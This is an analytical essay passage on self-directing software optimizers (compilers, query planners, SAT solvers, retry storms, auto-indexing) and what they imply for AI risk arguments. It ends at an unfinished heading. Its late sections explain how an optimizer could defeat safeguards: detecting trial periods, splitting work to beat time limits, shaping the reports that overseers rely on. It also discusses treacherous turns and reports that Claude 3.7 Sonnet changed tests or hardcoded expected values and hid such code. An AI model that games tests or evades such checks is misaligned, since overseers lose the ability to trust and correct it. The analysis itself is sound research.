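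In August 2021, Microsoft's browser security team reported that about 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, which Microsoft's Edge browser also uses, involved its JIT compiler. The team began testing a mode of Edge with the JIT compiler turned off, which also let the browser use some protections that don't work well alongside a JIT compiler. Scores on one JavaScript benchmark fell by as much as 58%, but the team said that users rarely noticed a difference in daily browsing. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people who may be targets of sophisticated attacks, also turns off JIT compilation for websites unless the user exempts a site.

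The 45% figure is for one engine over a short period, and it is a share of recorded vulnerabilities, not of attacks. Turning off the compiler leaves the other 55% in place. Still, the Edge experiment suggests that many people were accepting a large security risk for speed they seldom noticed.

### Wrong answers from databases

Bugs in a query planner can make supposedly equivalent plans return different rows. These bugs are hard to find because nobody knows in advance what a randomly generated query should return.

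Testers can send the same query to two databases and compare the results, but databases differ in the SQL they support and in how they interpret it. These differences kept CockroachDB's developers from using PostgreSQL, the most similar system, as a reference. Comparing one database with its optimizer on and off doesn't work well either, since users can't turn most optimizations off.

Rigger and Su (2020), in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction*, found a way to make the optimizer irrelevant. Their tool writes each query in two forms:

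1. The first form asks for the rows that meet some random condition. The planner can use an index or another shortcut to skip rows that it expects not to match.
2. The second form asks the database to report, for every row in the table, whether the condition is true. The database has to read all the rows, so the planner has almost nothing to optimize.

The number of rows from the first form should equal the number of "true" results from the second. If it doesn't, the database has a bug.

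In one test, a table in the SQLite database held the single value −1, and the condition checked whether the value began with a minus sign. The second form correctly reported "true", but the first returned no rows because SQLite had used an index to skip irrelevant rows and also skipped the matching one.

In five months of testing on SQLite, MariaDB, PostgreSQL and CockroachDB, Rigger and Su found 159 previously unknown bugs, and the developers fixed 141 of them. Optimization bugs accounted for 51 of the 159, and the others were crashes, failed internal checks and unexpected error messages. More than 100 of the 159 bugs were in SQLite, which researchers had already tested extensively with an earlier method.

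These numbers don't show how often ordinary users get wrong answers, because random queries are often ones that few people would write. The method can also miss errors. It normally compares only the number of rows, so it would miss a query that lost one correct row and gained one wrong row, although Rigger and Su found the counts sufficient in practice. It moves a query's filter but leaves explicit joins unchanged, so a faulty join can cause the same error in both versions.

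Later researchers therefore concentrated on joins. *Detecting Logic Bugs of Join Optimizations in DBMS* describes a method that splits one wide table into several. Joining the pieces should recover rows of the original table, so the tester knows the right answer in advance. Checking results against these known answers exposed some bugs that comparing different plans or versions with each other missed. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Logic Bugs in DBMS Inner Join Optimizations* (2026) traces many such bugs to mistakes in applying the algebraic rules that planners use to rewrite queries. These rules should guarantee that every plan returns the same rows. *Detecting DBMS Bugs by Constructing Equivalent Representations of Intermediate Query Results* (2026) offers another method, so researchers evidently don't consider the problem solved.

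Planner bugs of this kind fail the first test. Unlike in the password example, everybody agrees that a missing row is a bug, so the developers can fix it without first arguing about what the specification should cover.

### The slow cable that attracted traffic

Components can also do harm together when each is working as designed. Facebook engineer Nathan Bronson described one such case in *Solving the mystery of link imbalance* (2014).

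Facebook's data centres joined pairs of switches with bundles of cables. A switch assigned each connection to a cable by a fixed calculation on the addresses and port numbers at its two ends, so all the traffic on a connection used the same cable. This should have spread a large number of connections roughly evenly, but sometimes most of the active ones ended up on one cable, which became overloaded while the others were nearly idle. The imbalance continued after its original cause had ended.

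The cause was a rule for reusing database connections. Facebook's cache servers kept a pool of open connections, because opening a new one for every query takes time. The server gave each query the connection it had used most recently, and closed any connection that had been idle for 10 seconds. This kept the number of spare connections low.

When a user logged in after a long absence, a server might send 50 or 100 queries to one database at once. Queries on a congested cable finished last, perhaps by only a couple of milliseconds, so their connections returned to the pool last. The next queries used these connections first because they were the most recently used.

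Suppose a server has 100 connections spread equally over four cables, and one cable is slow. After a burst of 100 queries, the 25 connections on the slow cable are at the top of the pool. If the server then runs no more than 25 queries at a time, it uses only those connections, so the slow cable carries all its queries instead of a quarter. After 10 seconds, the server closes the other 75 connections. Hundreds of servers were following the same rule, so together they could overload a cable, which one server couldn't do alone.

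For two years, Facebook's engineers treated this as a problem with the switches. They worked with the manufacturers to detect an imbalance and quickly change the calculation that assigned connections to cables. As the network grew, this stopped working well, and relieving one cable often moved the problem to another. Once they found the cause, they made a simple fix on the servers, which now took the least recently used connection and replaced connections after a maximum age. This needed slightly more connections. The engineers then brought back the old rule, deliberately created congestion, and saw the imbalance disappear within seconds of switching to the new rule.

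No component was programmed to keep the cable full, though somebody who saw only the traffic might have suspected a program that was doing so and working around every attempt to stop it. The engineers solved the puzzle by imagining the components as "malicious actors colluding via covert channels" and asking how a switch could tell a cache server which cable a connection used. The delay conveyed that information. The connection pool had no information about cables and didn't measure how long queries took. It only kept connections in the order in which they came back.

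The same is true of the compilers and query planners. Each needed only a rule for saving time or resources, and the harm came from something the rule left out. None of them altered its own score or limits either, so they all pass the fourth test. The connection pool also passes the first, since every query returned the right data, but it fails the third because it slowed all other traffic on the cable.

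### Failures that outlast their cause

Facebook's engineers called the imbalance a metastable failure state. A failure is metastable if something temporary starts it and the system's own behaviour then keeps it going. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a general framework for such failures and noted that they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

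The best-known example is the retry storm. Programs often repeat a request if the answer doesn't arrive in time. This is sensible when a message has been lost, but if the server is overloaded, the repeats add to its work.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A server answers 3 requests per round, and when more than 4 are left waiting, clients resend the excess, up to 3 per round. If 8 requests arrive at once, the server answers 3 and leaves 5, so clients resend 1. The server then clears the queue of 6 in two rounds. If 10 requests arrive at once, the server answers 3 and leaves 7, so clients resend 3 and the queue returns to 10. The same thing happens in every later round, even if no new requests arrive.

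The researchers also proved that, in their model, a metastable state requires a feedback loop, in which some quantity depends on its own earlier value. But a loop alone isn't enough. The length of an ordinary queue depends on its length a moment ago, yet without the repeats the queue always drains.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) draws on a search of hundreds of public incident reports and studies 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. It attributes at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade to metastable failures. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Most outages with a known length lasted more than an hour, and one lasted over three days. In more than half of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly before the system could recover.

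The survey shows that some of the worst failures are metastable. It can't establish how common metastable failures are among all failures, because companies publish reports mainly on serious incidents and the researchers sometimes had to judge from incomplete descriptions.

Huang and colleagues trace these failures to optimizations for the common case. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests per second. Adding a cache that answers 90% of requests lets the system handle 3,000, because only 300 reach the database. The company needs much less hardware, and the system may run well for years. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. It may answer so late that the results never get back into the cache, and then repairing the cache doesn't end the overload.

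An AWS outage in October 2025 followed a similar course. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a timing fault in an automated system removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but customers still couldn't start new virtual servers.

The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew a lease, or temporary claim, on each server before using that server again. There were so many leases that the attempts to renew them timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart the machines that ran the system. The system had renewed all the leases by 5:28, about three hours after the original fault ended. AWS doesn't use the word "metastable",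 but its account fits the definition of a metastable failure.

Retry storms fail the third test because they deny service to people who had nothing to do with the original fault. They often also fail the second, because nothing outside the clients limits the total work that retries create. Limiting how many times a client may retry one request doesn't necessarily help. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that metastable failures can occur even when the number of retries is finite.

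They describe the faults as "sins of composition". Each component reacts to a disturbance in a way that would restore order if it were alone, but its reaction disturbs another component, which reacts in turn. Repeating a request lets a client recover from a lost message, and answering requests in order of arrival treats them fairly. Together, these two behaviors can keep a server busy with repeats of requests it has already answered. In the researchers' example, the server can escape this by answering original requests before repeats, without extra capacity or longer waits before clients retry.

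## What keeps these optimizers within limits?

Engineers restrict what these optimizers can choose, check their results, stop work that takes too long, undo changes that slowed things down, and let people overrule them. The first two methods help keep the answers correct, and the others mostly limit wasted time. Each method has failed somewhere, usually because it covered less than people assumed.

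### Plans that must give the same answer

Database developers use algebraic rules to try to ensure that a planner chooses only among plans that return the same rows. For example, joining A with B gives the same rows as joining B with A. If a condition mentions only one table, the database can also apply it before an ordinary join instead of after. Any plan the planner reaches through such rules returns the rows the user asked for, however bad the planner's estimates are. This protection adds no time when the query runs.

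Each rule has its own conditions. Suppose Ann works in a Denver department, Bo works in a Boston department, and Cy has no department. A query joins employees to their departments, keeping employees who have none, and then removes every row whose department isn't in Denver. It returns only Ann. If the planner applied the Denver condition to the department table before the join, the query would return all three people, with no department shown for Bo or Cy.

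Researchers have published query-rewriting rules that turned out to change a query's results. In 1982 Won Kim described a way to turn nested queries into joins, which databases can often run much faster. Werner Kiessling later showed that this method loses rows when the nested query counts something and the count is zero, because an ordinary join produces no row for an item without matches. Database researchers call this the COUNT bug. Tools such as Cosette can sometimes prove that two queries always return the same rows, or find small tables on which they differ. No tool can settle every case, because whether two queries are equivalent is undecidable in general.

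The rules also depend on the code beneath them being correct. Reading a table through an index should return the same rows as scanning it, but according to the release notes for PostgreSQL 19, one type of index on network addresses was broken and could leave out rows, so the planner could change the answer by choosing that index. The developers made a different type the default, and the upgrade tool will not upgrade databases that still contain the broken type.

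### Proofs from SAT solvers

Users don't need to trust a SAT solver if a separate program can check each answer. For a satisfiable formula, the checker substitutes the solver's values and tests whether every clause is true. For an unsatisfiable one, the solver writes a log of the clauses it derived, usually in a format called DRAT, and the checker verifies them one at a time.

The earlier example had the clauses "x or y", "not x or y", "not y or z" and "not y or not z". Its proof has only two steps:

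1. The solver claims that y is true. The checker supposes that y is false. The first clause then forces x to be true and the second forces it to be false, so the claim holds.
2. The solver claims a contradiction. With y true, the third clause forces z to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so this claim holds too.

The checker only follows forced values and never has to guess, so it can be much simpler than the solver. DRAT also lets a solver add some clauses that don't follow from the formula, provided they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The solver can delete clauses it no longer needs, which speeds up checking.

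Checking a proof can still take longer than solving the problem. SAT Competition 2020 allowed 5,000 seconds to solve a formula and 40,000 seconds to check the proof. Proofs can also be very large. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on a question about Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². They showed that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

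A checker can also have faults. DRAT-trim, the best-known checker, skips some of the deletions in a log, so its verdict on a proof can differ from the one the format's definition requires. Researchers have since written checkers with machine-checked proofs of correctness. But a solver's proof covers only the formula, so if an engineer translates a chip design into the wrong formula, the checker will accept a valid proof that doesn't apply to that design.

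### Checking a compiler's changes

Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. A tool checks each piece of code the compiler changed, rather than proving the whole compiler correct. In 2021, Nuno Lopes and colleagues published one such tool, Alive2, for LLVM, the compiler toolkit that PostgreSQL uses. Alive2 turns the old and new code into logical formulas and has a solver look for an input on which the new code does something the old code couldn't have done.

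Suppose a compiler replaces x × 2 ÷ 2 with x, where x is an 8-bit number that wraps to 0 after 255. If x is 200, the original code doubles it to 400, which wraps to 144, then halves that to 72. The replacement gives 200, so a tool that uses a solver to check the change would find a counterexample. If the language leaves overflow undefined, the original code has no correct result for 200, and the tool would accept the change.

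Lopes and colleagues ran the checker Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. The work also led to eight corrections to LLVM's reference manual, because people had disagreed about what some instructions meant. A checker needs an exact definition of correct behaviour, and writing that definition can expose problems before the checker runs.

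The solver's work grows quickly with the size of the code, so Alive2 follows each loop for only a limited number of iterations. If it stops after four, it will miss a bug that first appears on the tenth. It also doesn't catch the security problems described earlier, because the language's rules allow a compiler to remove an overflow check that relies on undefined behaviour, or the code that overwrites a password with zeros.

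### Limits from outside the optimizer

The limits on planning don't restrict how long the chosen plan runs, but an administrator can set a separate time limit on the query. PostgreSQL's statement_timeout setting, off by default, cancels any statement that runs longer than a specified time. It depends only on elapsed time, so it works whatever the planner estimated.

The disadvantage of a time limit is that a cancelled query returns nothing. If a query needs 61 seconds and the limit is 60, the database does almost all the work and throws it away. A program that retries automatically will waste another minute and may add to a retry storm.

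When several processes share a job, a limit also has to apply to their combined work. PostgreSQL reclaims the space left by deleted rows by vacuuming, and administrators can make vacuuming pause each time it uses up a work budget, so that it doesn't slow other users' queries. According to PostgreSQL, when processes vacuumed in parallel, each used to count only its own work. With a budget of 200 units between pauses, four processes could use 800 units in total while each stayed within its limit. In version 19 the processes share one budget, which may make vacuuming slower.

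### Doubling the budget

Choosing a time limit is hard when nobody knows how long the work should take. One solution is to start with a small limit and double it after each failure. If the right plan takes 17 units, limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are too small, and 32 is enough. The six limits total 63 units, which is less than four times the 17 needed.

The same guarantee holds for any required budget c of at least 1 unit. If the first budget isn't enough, the last budget that fails is less than c, so the one that succeeds is less than 2c. The earlier budgets add up to less than the successful one, so the total is less than 4c.

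Doubling gives the best guarantee of this kind. If each budget is r times the previous one, the same reasoning gives a limit of r²/(r − 1) times c, which is 4c when r is 2 and 4.5c when r is either 1.5 or 3. A smaller r wastes more on failed attempts, while a larger r can make the last budget far larger than needed.

If the database ran the same 17-unit plan every time, the last attempt would stop after 17 units and the total would be only 48. The guarantee of four times covers the harder case where the plan that finishes is not the best one and may use its whole budget.

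That case arises in plan bouquets, which Anshuman Dutt and Jayant Haritsa proposed in 2014. The planner finds the best plan for each possible set of row counts and groups these plans by the estimated work they require. The database then tries the groups in order, with a limit on work that doubles from one group to the next, until a plan finishes. It never has to estimate the uncertain row counts. If a group contains up to three plans, the database may have to try all of them, so the guaranteed limit rises from 4 times the work of the best plan to 12 times.

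The proof assumes that the cost formula is accurate once the row counts are right, and that a plan's cost never falls when it processes more rows. The first assumption is only roughly true, but it is safer than trusting the row estimates, which caused far larger errors in the tests on film data. Preparing the bouquet takes many planning runs, so the method suits queries that people run repeatedly.

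### Guarantees without cost estimates

SkinnerDB, by Immanuel Trummer and colleagues, chooses join orders without a cost formula. It divides a query's run into many short slices, picks a join order for each slice, and favours the orders that have made the most progress. Its developers proved a limit on its regret, which is the difference between its expected running time and the time it would have taken using the best join order from the start. That limit still allows it to be slower than the best order by a factor that grows with the number of tables.

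The guarantee requires a database that can stop one join order, save the partial results and switch to another with little overhead, which most databases can't do. It also depends on the assumption that progress in a short slice indicates how good the order is overall. If both conditions hold, a bad join order wastes only a few slices.

Structured procrastination, proposed by Robert Kleinberg, Kevin Leyton-Brown and Brendan Lucier in 2017, gives a similar guarantee for algorithm configuration. If a configuration doesn't solve a training problem within its time limit, the configurator doubles the limit, puts the run at the back of a queue and does other work first. It concentrates on whichever configuration could still be the fastest. With high probability, it ends with a configuration whose average time is close to the best available, if the user disregards the small share of runs that are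 slowest.

The guarantee assumes that the training problems are a random sample of those the user will face later, and that a run which ends early has solved the problem. The settings that made Glucose give fast wrong answers would also score very well under this method, so the solver still needs a wrapper that checks its answers.

Other methods keep an ordinary planner but limit how wrong it can be. If a table has 1,000 customers and none has more than 50 orders, joining customers to orders can't produce more than 50,000 rows. Leis and colleagues describe two systems, SafeBound and LpBound, that derive such limits from statistics. Because ordinary estimates are often closer to the truth, Leis and colleagues suggest that databases could use both, with the limits containing the largest errors.

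A database can also make the join order matter less. An algorithm that Mihalis Yannakakis published in 1981 first removes rows that can't contribute to the result, so for a large class of queries its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tables and the result. However, it reads the tables twice. Leis and colleagues point out that this makes it slower on many queries than an ordinary plan with the right join order. Even a small overhead can stop a database company from adopting a safer method.

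### Trying a change and undoing it

Some choices, such as adding a database index, are hard to judge in advance but easy to reverse. Suppose a new index saves 50 milliseconds on each of 1,000 searches an hour, or 50 seconds in total. If the table also receives 100,000 changes an hour and updating the index adds 1 millisecond to each, the updates take an extra 100 seconds, twice the time the index saves.

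Microsoft runs a service that automatically creates indexes in Azure SQL Database, its cloud database. According to *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019), the service had been generally available for more than two years, was recommending indexes for every database, and had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of them. It had also removed around 11% of the indexes it created because they had made queries much slower.

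The optimizer's curse may partly explain why the service has to remove about 11% of the indexes it creates, since it recommends those with the best estimated benefits. That figure covers only the slowdowns that the service detected, so the true share of harmful indexes could be higher.

According to Microsoft's current documentation, the service starts building an index only when the database isn't busy, but it won't pause if the database becomes busy later. It doesn't recommend an index that would fill more than 90% of the allowed space, or one for a table whose main data is larger than 10 gigabytes. After building an index, it measures the affected queries for between 30 minutes and 72 hours, depending on how often they run. It removes the index if it finds no significant improvement, and does so immediately if queries become slower.

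Microsoft describes these operations as fully safe for performance, but Azure SQL Database has automatic index creation and removal turned off by default. It turns on only a milder feature, which returns a query to its old plan when the new one is slower. SQL database in Fabric, a newer product, has automatic index creation on by default.

Trial and rollback can fail if data from slow runs arrives too late. A Microsoft support article describes a query that finishes in milliseconds on some runs and takes minutes on others. The fast runs finish first, so the database may compare plans before any slow run has finished. If 15 runs take 5 milliseconds each and 5 runs take 4 minutes each, the average is 5 milliseconds after one minute but about 60 seconds once all 20 have finished.

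Microsoft's remedy is an optional setting that makes the database check again five minutes after it first notices a change of plan. The second check would catch the 4-minute runs in the example, but 10-minute runs would still be unfinished by then.

People can also bypass the trial without realizing it. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018) notes that if an administrator creates a recommended index by hand, the database doesn't check the result, so it won't undo a bad one. Likewise, Microsoft (2017) explained that the database keeps checking a query plan it has forced itself and releases it if it isn't helping, but neither checks nor releases a plan that a person has forced.

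The database from Oracle, another large database company, can undo a change more selectively. If a new index speeds up most queries but slows one, it can keep the index and return that one query to its earlier plan. *AIM* (Yadav, Valluri and Zaït, 2026) describes an index manager at Meta that relies less on the query planner's estimates and comes with a "no regression" guarantee for production workloads. Meta has tested it on thousands of databases. Such a guarantee can only be as reliable as the sample of queries it is based on, and that sample can easily omit a report that somebody runs only once a year.

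All these methods need a fallback. A database can drop an index without losing any data, SATzilla can switch to its backup solver, and PostgreSQL can use its interpreter. Falling back does not recover the time users lost during the trial.

### Overruling the planner

Most large databases let users add hints to a query, such as an instruction to use a certain index or join order. This lets an administrator fix a slow query immediately. But the hint stays in place as the data changes, and the plan it requires may become a bad one.

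Oracle's plan baselines are less rigid. The database keeps a list of accepted plans for a query. If the planner produces a new plan, the database records it but keeps using an accepted one until a test shows that the new plan is faster. Baselines delay some improvements but make sudden slowdowns less common.

SQLite, a small database that runs inside phones and web browsers, offers a stability guarantee. When a developer turns it on, SQLite always uses the same plan for the same query unless the SQLite version, the statistics or the structure of the database changes. A phone has no administrator to repair a bad plan, so the developer needs to know that customers will get the plan that worked in testing. The guarantee requires the planner to ignore the values that users type in. In the earlier example of searching for cars by make, it would use the same plan for rare makes and for Hondas,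 regardless of how many cars of each there are.

PostgreSQL's developers argued about hints for about twenty years before version 19 added the pg_plan_advice extension. According to the commit message, quoted in *Waiting for PostgreSQL 19* (2026), the extension can stabilize some choices so that the planner "cannot reverse course without authorization", but terrible outcomes are also possible. Robert Haas, who wrote the extension, committed it without expecting much more feedback in that release cycle. In *Re: pg_plan_advice* (2026), he judged that more people would be sad if it missed the release than if it went in, but added that this judgment might prove "catastrophically wrong".

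The extension can describe the planner's choices in a short text, which a user can edit and give back to the planner. A companion extension, pg_stash_advice, stores the text and applies it whenever the same query runs, so PostgreSQL users can fix a slow plan without changing their application.

The advice works by ruling out alternatives. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_plan_advice* documentation, a user can get only a plan that the planner would have considered anyway. Advice cannot restore a plan that the planner left out because it would return the wrong rows. Users can therefore override the planner's speed estimates while the algebraic rules still protect the answer.

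Advice to the planner can still make a query much slower. In one example from the documentation, the advice says to start with a table that isn't in the query. The planner then rules out every direct join between the two real tables, because the missing table is supposed to come first. It still has to return a plan, so it picks one of the joins it had ruled out and uses a nested-loop join instead of the hash join it would have chosen without advice.

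An old argument against hints is that they hide faults in the planner. If users can force a good plan, they report fewer bad ones, so the developers have less information and less reason to improve the planner. Euler Taveira repeated this argument in the discussion Fennema-Nio started about turning off JIT compilation.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. PostgreSQL went without official hints for decades, and in the tests on film data its row estimates were still worse than those of the best commercial system. But commercial database companies have more money to spend on their planners, so the comparison isn't conclusive. In any case, an administrator whose website has stopped working can't wait a year for the next release. Since a stored piece of advice records exactly which choice a user wanted to change, developers could learn from it if users shared it.

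### Could an optimizer get round these safeguards?

Engineers built some of these safeguards in from the start. Relational databases had algebraic rules before they had good planners, and Das and colleagues designed Azure's index service to detect slowdowns because they knew the estimates were unreliable. Engineers added other safeguards after something went wrong. Microsoft added the second check on query plans after early measurements hid slow runs, and PostgreSQL's developers made vacuum workers share a budget because their separate budgets were too large in total.

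None of the optimizers in this record had a description of its own safeguards, so the record can't show how well those safeguards would limit an optimizer that did. But some safeguards depend much more than others on the optimizer lacking such a description.

The algebraic rules and the proof checkers depend least on the optimizer's lack of information about them. If every plan in the option set returns the right rows, an optimizer gains nothing from information about why. Even a solver with a full description of a correct proof checker couldn't write a valid proof of a false claim. A wrong answer could get through only because of a bug, such as PostgreSQL's faulty index type or an error in the checker. Such bugs are a real weakness, because even SMAC, which had no description of Glucose's code, found a bug in it by trial and error.

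A time limit holds if the optimizer can't change the clock or start work that the clock doesn't cover. An optimizer that takes the rules into account could divide a long job into many short ones, each within the limit. Roughly this happened unintentionally with PostgreSQL's vacuum workers, so a limit on the total is safer than a limit on each part.

Trial and rollback would be the easiest safeguard to defeat, because it works only if a change performs later as it did in the trial. An index that helps during a 72-hour trial but later slows month-end accounting can already pass by chance. An optimizer that could detect the trial could pass deliberately by choosing changes that did well only while it was running.

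Human control has a similar weakness, because administrators learn about the planner's choices mainly from the database's own reports. A PostgreSQL extension reports whether a plan followed the user's advice, but according to its documentation, its own checks are fairly superficial and only the planner can determine what will work. An administrator can get better evidence by timing the query from another machine, because that measurement doesn't rely on the database's reports.

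## How far do the precedents carry over to AI systems?

The precedents carry over fairly well to AI systems that choose from a short list of options, such as a router that picks a language model for each request, and poorly to AI agents that write code, use tools and get some of their aims from training. Query planners and compilers show that a program can direct its own computation for decades without becoming dangerous. This is weak evidence about far more capable programs, because no query planner or compiler could have found the plans that worry Bostrom.

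### The argument from precedent

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Ordinary software already directs its own computation.
2. While doing this, it has stayed bounded and mostly benign.
3. Directing one's own computation is therefore not in itself dangerous.
4. A capable AI that directs its own computation will probably stay bounded and mostly benign too.

A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* points out that people have plenty of experience with tools that don't become agents, such as hammers, digital watches, repair manuals, contact management software and compilers. The commenter then asks whether a program might start to act like an agent at some level of complexity, even if it didn't look like AI.

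Few people dispute that software directs its own computation. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, used this point against Karnofsky, who had expected AI to develop as a tool because most software naturally makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky noted that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's approval. He argued that people notice the small part of software they interact with and overlook the rest, and that programmers leave people out of a decision when consulting them would be too burdensome or add too little.

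The same fact makes self-directed computation look ordinary, but it also suggests that human approval will disappear wherever it is slow. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* illustrates this with a trading program. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of trading.

The claim that software has stayed bounded and mostly benign needs more qualification. Query planners limit the time they spend planning, but the plans they choose can run all night. Compilers have removed code that erased passwords from memory, and retry rules have kept whole services down for hours. People also fixed the software's options, wrote its objectives and prevented it from changing its own limits, so the record supports the claim only for software under those conditions.

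Even with that qualification, the third step follows if "in itself" means "always". A single query planner that has directed its own computation for years without trying to acquire more machines is enough to refute the claim that all such programs eventually try to. But Bostrom never made that claim, and answering him requires the fourth step, which holds only if an AI resembles the precedents in whatever kept them safe.

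### Evidence from below a threshold

Bostrom holds that dangerous plans "come into view" only when software is capable enough. If he is right, weak software would have a clean record whether or not strong software is dangerous.

A small calculation shows what a clean record can and can't rule out. Suppose someone starts out thinking that three views are equally likely. The first is that directing its own computation never leads a program to seize resources. The second is that it does so only above a level of ability that no past program has reached. The third is that every program that directs its own computation has a 1% chance of seizing resources each year. Suppose the record then covers 500 program-years without a case.

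| View | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never dangerous | 33.3% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Dangerous only above a threshold | 33.3% | 100% | 49.8% |
| 1% risk per program per year | 33.3% | 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7% | 0.3% |

The record nearly rules out the view that every program carries some risk. It doesn't change how likely the other two views are relative to each other, and another 5,000 program-years wouldn't either.

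This means that the precedents are evidence neither for nor against Bostrom's claim. The phrase "sufficiently high" leaves the threshold unspecified. Useful evidence has to come from systems much closer to that threshold than a database is, or from an argument about what such systems would be like.

One of Armstrong's critics thought future tools would probably build on earlier generations that hadn't turned themselves into agents. He reasonably wanted research on whether to expect a sudden break, which others seemed to assume. If abilities grow gradually, developers may see small failures before large ones. But they also get more chances to approve steps that look harmless. Another commenter raised this problem, asking how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

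Gwern argues that if, as Bostrom claims, only highly capable systems can find creative plans, then anyone who wants a tool that capable has to let it find them. He writes that a linear model may be very safe, but that it would be hopeless to expect everyone to use linear models instead of neural networks. If he is right, a highly capable tool can't have the narrow set of options that kept query planners safe.

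### Selecting a plan and controlling a process

The word "optimizer" covers two different activities, and the precedents include both. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls one of them selection. A selection process tries options one after another, scores each, and returns the best it has found. Only the final answer matters, so trying a bad option wastes nothing but time. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly changes a candidate solution and compares the results.

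In control, each action affects what the system can do next. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to adjust its course but can't go back to try another path.

An ordinary query planner is a selection process, so it can reject millions of bad plans without running them. IBM's learning planner was partly a controller, because it learned by running bad plans. An AI agent that sends messages and deletes files is mostly a controller. It may consider several plans before acting, but it can't take back a message it has sent.

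The two activities also combine. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program, which examines many moves before making one. Conversely, a clever search contains a controller, because each option it tries uses processing time that it can't recover. Demski notes that some search algorithms build a model of which options are likely to be good, and may plan their next trial by searching that model. SMAC, the configurator that tuned Glucose, works roughly like this. So searches that manage themselves, which are the starting point of Bostrom's argument, already exist.

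A controller that searches for a plan scores its options in a model, but its success depends on what happens in the world. The plans it can find depend heavily on what the model covers. A query planner's model contains only tables, indexes and the estimated resources each operation uses, so its mistakes are about those things. If a controller's model also covered the machine's owner, the search could produce a different kind of plan, one that takes the owner into account.

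Demski's examples also suggest that looking for an internal search is a poor test of danger. A plant achieves complicated things without any apparent internal target, and a controller of that kind might do severe harm. Among the precedents, Facebook's connection pool and clients that resend requests did no searching, yet they harmed more bystanders than most query planners do. But Demski thinks that harm without planning wouldn't include a "treacherous turn", in which a system deliberately behaves well until it can safely stop. Facebook's engineers could fix the pool by changing one rule, because the pool wasn't planning around them.

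Demski considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, and ends by saying he is probably still somewhat confused about the distinction.

### Optimizers that nobody wrote

People wrote the optimizers in databases and compilers, including their objectives. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what might happen if training produced an optimizer instead.

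"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The person who designed the cap was the optimizer. By this definition a query planner is an optimizer, since it searches through plans and scores them with a cost formula. Introsort isn't, because it switches algorithms based on a counter and doesn't score its options.

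Training a neural network is also optimization, a search for weights that do well on a base objective, such as a reward the programmers chose. The resulting network usually just maps inputs to outputs, but it might itself carry out a search if searching helped it do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. The programmers didn't write the mesa-objective, and it need not match the base objective.

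"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a program trained to find the door in a maze. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would get identical scores. If the doors in a new maze are blue and some other objects are red, the second program may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. After training, the program's actions depend on the objective it acquired, and the reward no longer affects them.

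Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The Glucose case was a failure of outer alignment, because the configurator minimized the measured run time as instructed, but the measurement did not account for wrong answers. The precedents include many failures of this kind but no clear test of inner alignment, because an engineer can find a query planner's objective by reading its code.

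Solver portfolios are slightly closer to AI systems, because part of a portfolio is learned. In SATzilla, though, the learned part only predicts run times, so a bad prediction can send a formula to the wrong solver but can't change SATzilla's goal.

How much this matters depends on whether training produces networks with their own objectives. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions for producing any were very poorly understood. They assumed that internal search is enough to make a system's aims coherent, but said this assumption needed more work.

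*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues more confidently that AIs are "grown, not crafted", and so already do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet said the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or changing the tests. Users also reported that it sometimes hid such code in other files.

The cheating alone doesn't show that the model had acquired an aim of its own, since SMAC also exploited a fault without having any description of it. Hiding the cheating would be stronger evidence, because it suggests some representation of what the user wanted. But the claim that the model hid it rests on users' reports, and a model could also put code in an odd place for more ordinary reasons.

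### Could a capable AI remain a service?

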